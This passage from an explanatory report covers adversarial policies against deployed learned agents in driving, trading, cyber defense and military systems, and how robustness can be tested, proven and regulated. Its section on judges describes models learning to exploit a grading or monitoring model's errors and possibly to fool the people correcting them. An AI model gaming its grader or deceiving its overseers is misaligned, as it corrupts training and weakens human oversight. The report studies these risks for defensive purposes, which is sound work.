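| Cyber defense | Intruders | Send any file or traffic that the network accepts | Learned detectors are common, self-directed defenders less so |
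| Military | Enemy forces | Almost anything physically possible | In tests, with much of the operational use secret |

#### Driving

Waymo's driverless taxis are the most visible case. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the company was deploying them in 15 US cities by August and that the taxis kept encountering situations they had not been prepared for. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that, according to Waymo's data, its cars have significantly fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, but that a CNN investigation found disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Driving systems, like Go-playing agents, can evidently perform well on average and still fail in odd ways.

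Some people are also hostile to self-driving cars. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes vandalism that left a passenger helpless. But vandals can stop a car without exploiting a flaw in its driving policy, since even a car that drives correctly will stop for a person standing in front of it.

These are ordinary faults and vandalism. The idea that somebody would train an adversary against a fleet is still conjecture. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests that a company might want to crash a rival brand's cars, but its attacks took place in a simple simulator.

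#### Automated trading

The best-documented exploit of a deployed system comes from Norway, though as far as anyone has reported, it didn't involve a learned agent. Two day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, separately worked out how the trading algorithm of Timber Hill, a US broker, reacted to certain trades. The Norwegian supreme court's judgment (Norges Høyesterett, 2012) describes a weakness in the algorithm's programming that let traders manipulate its prices.

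A trader could profit from such a weakness, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a program trades a stock at $10.00 a share and raises its price by 5 cents after every purchase, however small. A trader buys 1,000 shares, then makes three purchases of ten shares each. The price is now $10.20. If the program will buy back all 1,030 shares at that price, the trader makes $203.

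Larsen told a newspaper that the system was "fairly obvious" and that a few trades against it were enough to see how it behaved, according to Information Age. A network trained by reinforcement learning would probably be harder to predict, but an attacker could use a learning algorithm to work out how it behaves.

A lower court had given the two day traders suspended prison sentences and fines. Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* reports that they won on appeal and that the supreme court then narrowly cleared their trades as legal, by three votes to two, finding that the men had acted openly.

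#### Cyber defense

An intruder can practice under better conditions than most attackers. Many organizations buy the same security product, so an intruder can buy it too and test files or traffic on a private copy until something gets through. This testing doesn't alert the organizations the intruder plans to attack.

Companies have used machine-learning models to spot malicious files for years, and they now also use language-model agents to sort alerts. In published research, reinforcement-learning agents that reconfigure a network on their own have mostly defended simulated networks. It is therefore reasonable to infer from how the attack works that adversarial policies endanger such agents, but there is no well-documented case.

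#### Military systems

Armed forces have the strongest motive of all to find an opponent's blind spots, and the money to look for them. They also have more ways to exploit them. Ma and colleagues point out that war lacks the clear rules and fairness of a game. They express the most that an adversary could gain as

$$C = C(\pi_\nu) + C(e)$$

Better training can reduce the first term, which comes from weaknesses in the victim's policy, but not the second, which comes from weaknesses in the rules of the contest.

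In 2020 a reinforcement-learning agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights organized by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and machine-learning agents have since flown a real test aircraft. Like AlphaGo's five games against Lee Sedol, the five dogfights measured how well the agent performs against a skilled opponent who isn't exploiting a known weakness. An enemy that captured or copied such an agent could fly against it in simulation millions of times to search for weaknesses. It isn't publicly known whether anyone has done this.

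### When the victim is a judge

The victim can also be a model that grades or monitors another model. FAR AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) uses "main system" for the model that acts in the world and "helper" for the model that trains or checks it.

Developers often train a language model by having a helper score its answers. The score is the answer's true quality plus the helper's error:

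$$\hat r(x) = r(x) + e(x)$$

Training favors answers with a high score, whether the score comes from the answer's quality or the helper's error. Suppose a good answer has a quality of 6 and the helper scores it correctly. A bad answer has a quality of 2, but the helper overrates it by 5. The bad answer scores 7, so training favors it. This can happen without the main system intending to deceive. Ordinary training against a frozen helper reinforces whatever exploits the helper's errors, just as the Go adversary's training reinforced whatever beat KataGo.

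The risk depends on how much the main system gains by fooling the helper and how well it can do so. FAR AI's researchers rate the risk high when the helper's scores are the training reward. They rate it low to medium when the main system only imitates examples, because it then gains nothing from a high score. However, imitation also tends to limit the system to about human performance.

A helper that only inspects the finished model is safer too, because the model isn't trained against it. But developers can accidentally undo this protection by retraining until a model passes, which selects for faults the inspection misses. If every training run produces a faulty model and the inspection misses one fault in 20, they will release a faulty model after 20 runs on average.

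People can correct a helper's scores during training, but the main system may learn to exploit an error before anyone notices, or learn to fool the people as well. These ratings are the researchers' judgments from 2023, not measurements, but it is well established that models regularly learn to earn rewards in ways their developers didn't want.

### Reasons for less concern

Most safety-critical systems have other protections that can keep a blind spot in the policy from causing an accident, and some of these would work well against adversarial policies.

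Having a person take over helps when the failure is slow and someone can see it coming. A driverless taxi that has stopped can wait for a remote operator, but a trading program can lose money faster than a person can intervene. A system that alerts people only when its confidence is low may also fail to alert them in time. KataGo, for example, estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until its ring of stones was nearly captured.

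Independent safeguards can catch the error. If a policy and its backup each fail once in 1,000 cases, and the failures are unrelated, they fail together once in a million. But an opponent can search for cases where both fail, and two networks trained on similar data may share many of them. Simple limits, such as a cap on order size, are more dependable because they work the same way whatever caused the trading program's error. In the invented example above, a safeguard that cut the cost of each failure from $1 million to $20,000 would reduce the yearly loss from $51 million to about $1 million, even if the blind spot remained.

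FAR AI's researchers favor this approach for AI systems in general. They would consider the problem solved if nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, even if someone could keep tricking it into giving them 10% more in every trade.

**Attackers may not get enough practice.** Someone who cut in front of one company's self-driving taxis a million times would attract attention. This is probably the best reason to think that the Go results overstate the danger on the road. The risk of being noticed offers less protection when attackers can buy a copy of the system, build a good simulator or, as in Norway, learn enough from a handful of trades.

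The law deters people from causing crashes, because doing so is a crime and the culprit is usually at the scene. Deterrence is much weaker against anonymous intruders and hardly applies to an enemy army. The Norwegian case also shows that judges may disagree about whether exploiting a program is illegal.

Many systems have no opponent. A robot arm behind a factory fence handles only what the factory sends it, so its failure rate in ordinary trials is the right figure to use, and the argument about adversaries mostly doesn't apply. Rare events still matter. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) stresses that systems in open, high-stakes settings have to endure unusual events. A change of supplier or a flood can make an unusual situation common even if nobody intends it.

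Adversarial policies are therefore most concerning where an opponent has a motive to attack and a way to practice against the system, and where the failure would be too fast or too large for other safeguards to contain. Cyber defense and military systems can meet all three conditions. Driving usually involves severe failures but fewer determined opponents.

### What assurance is possible

Nobody can test a complex agent against every possible opponent, but a developer can report how it performed against attackers with specified resources. For example, the developer might report that no attacker with a copy of the system, a stated amount of computation and a stated number of attempts succeeded more than 1% of the time. A buyer can then judge whether real opponents are likely to have greater resources.

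Testing also requires varied attackers. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) studied attackers that slightly alter what a simulated robot observes in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*. They trained one type of attacker with 432 combinations of settings and used them all against robots trained with six defenses. The strongest 5% of attackers were largely different for each defense. A developer who reused the settings that had beaten another robot could easily conclude that a vulnerable robot was safe.

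Andam and colleagues tested each agent against 2,328 trained attackers, including repeated runs and two other types of attack, while earlier work typically used 30 to 200. Testing the six defenses took about 8,300 processor-hours per type of robot, which most companies that build safety-critical systems can afford.

Averages over so many attackers can hide the failures that matter. Andam and colleagues therefore recommend conditional value at risk, the average score against the worst few attackers. If *R*₍₁₎ is the agent's lowest score, *R*₍₂₎ the next lowest and so on, then

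$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_{(i)}, \qquad k = \alpha N$$

where *N* is the number of attackers and α the share to count. Suppose one agent scores 1,000 against 98 attackers and 0 against two, while another scores 900 against all 100. The first has the better average, 980 to 900. With α at 2%, the first scores 0 and the second still scores 900.

On two of the three simulated robots, the defense that scored best in normal conditions scored worst under attack. On one of them, its score fell from 5,666 to −89, while the score of the researchers' own method fell from 4,781 to 4,111. These results concern altered observations, but opponents trained to make legal moves also depend on their settings, so the lesson about variety probably applies to them too.

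#### Proofs

A mathematical guarantee would remove the need to test against every attacker. *PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) offers one for two-player zero-sum games. The method trains several policies for each player. At every step, it trains each policy against the opponent in the pool that does best against that policy. Guo and colleagues prove that this process approaches a Nash equilibrium, which guarantees each player a minimum average result.

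In tests on simulated robots, Pong and StarCraft II, newly trained adversaries generally won less often against PATROL's agents than against agents trained by self-play. They also did no better than the opponents PATROL had trained alongside its agents. In four-legged sumo, where attacks had never worked well, PATROL's advantage over self-play was small.

PATROL's guarantee sets a minimum level of performance but doesn't specify how high that minimum is. In You Shall Not Pass, one of PATROL's two players won only 24% of games against the other, so even a perfect guarantee might allow that player to lose three games in four. The proof describes what training approaches in the long run, but real training runs stop earlier. It doesn't cover games in which players take turns, such as Go, and Guo and colleagues haven't extended the method to games with more than two players, which would include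 most traffic. Training also takes more computation.

Guo and colleagues used the same attack settings against every agent to keep the comparison fair, but Andam and colleagues' findings suggest that choosing settings separately for each agent might have produced stronger attacks on PATROL.

Other proofs cover a slightly different system from the one in use. Ahmed calculates how much a robot's observations can change before its action changes, but the calculation applies to a version of the policy that averages over random noise, and the robots run the policy without that averaging.

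#### Rules and updates

Regulators have begun to ask for resistance to attack, mostly in general terms. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts to exploit their weaknesses, including inputs designed to cause mistakes. The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for systems that work as expected against opponents who adapt. A 2010 US Securities and Exchange Commission rule instead requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset thresholds, whatever program produced them. None of these specifies how many attackers or how much computation a system must withstand.

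Developers can also repair a system after deployment, and a fix can reach every copy at once, which is an advantage over retraining thousands of people. But a fix may not work. Hawkins (2026) reports in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* that some of the taxis' mistakes persisted after a software update. Guo and colleagues assume that a defender can retrain an agent after watching it lose many times, which is reasonable for a game company. For a car, those losses would be crashes, so its developers have to find most of the attacks before the car goes on the road.

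Updating can also introduce new faults, which is the reason Gleave and colleagues give for freezing a validated system. The 3,000 clean trials tested the old policy, so after an update the developer has to repeat them, along with the attacks.
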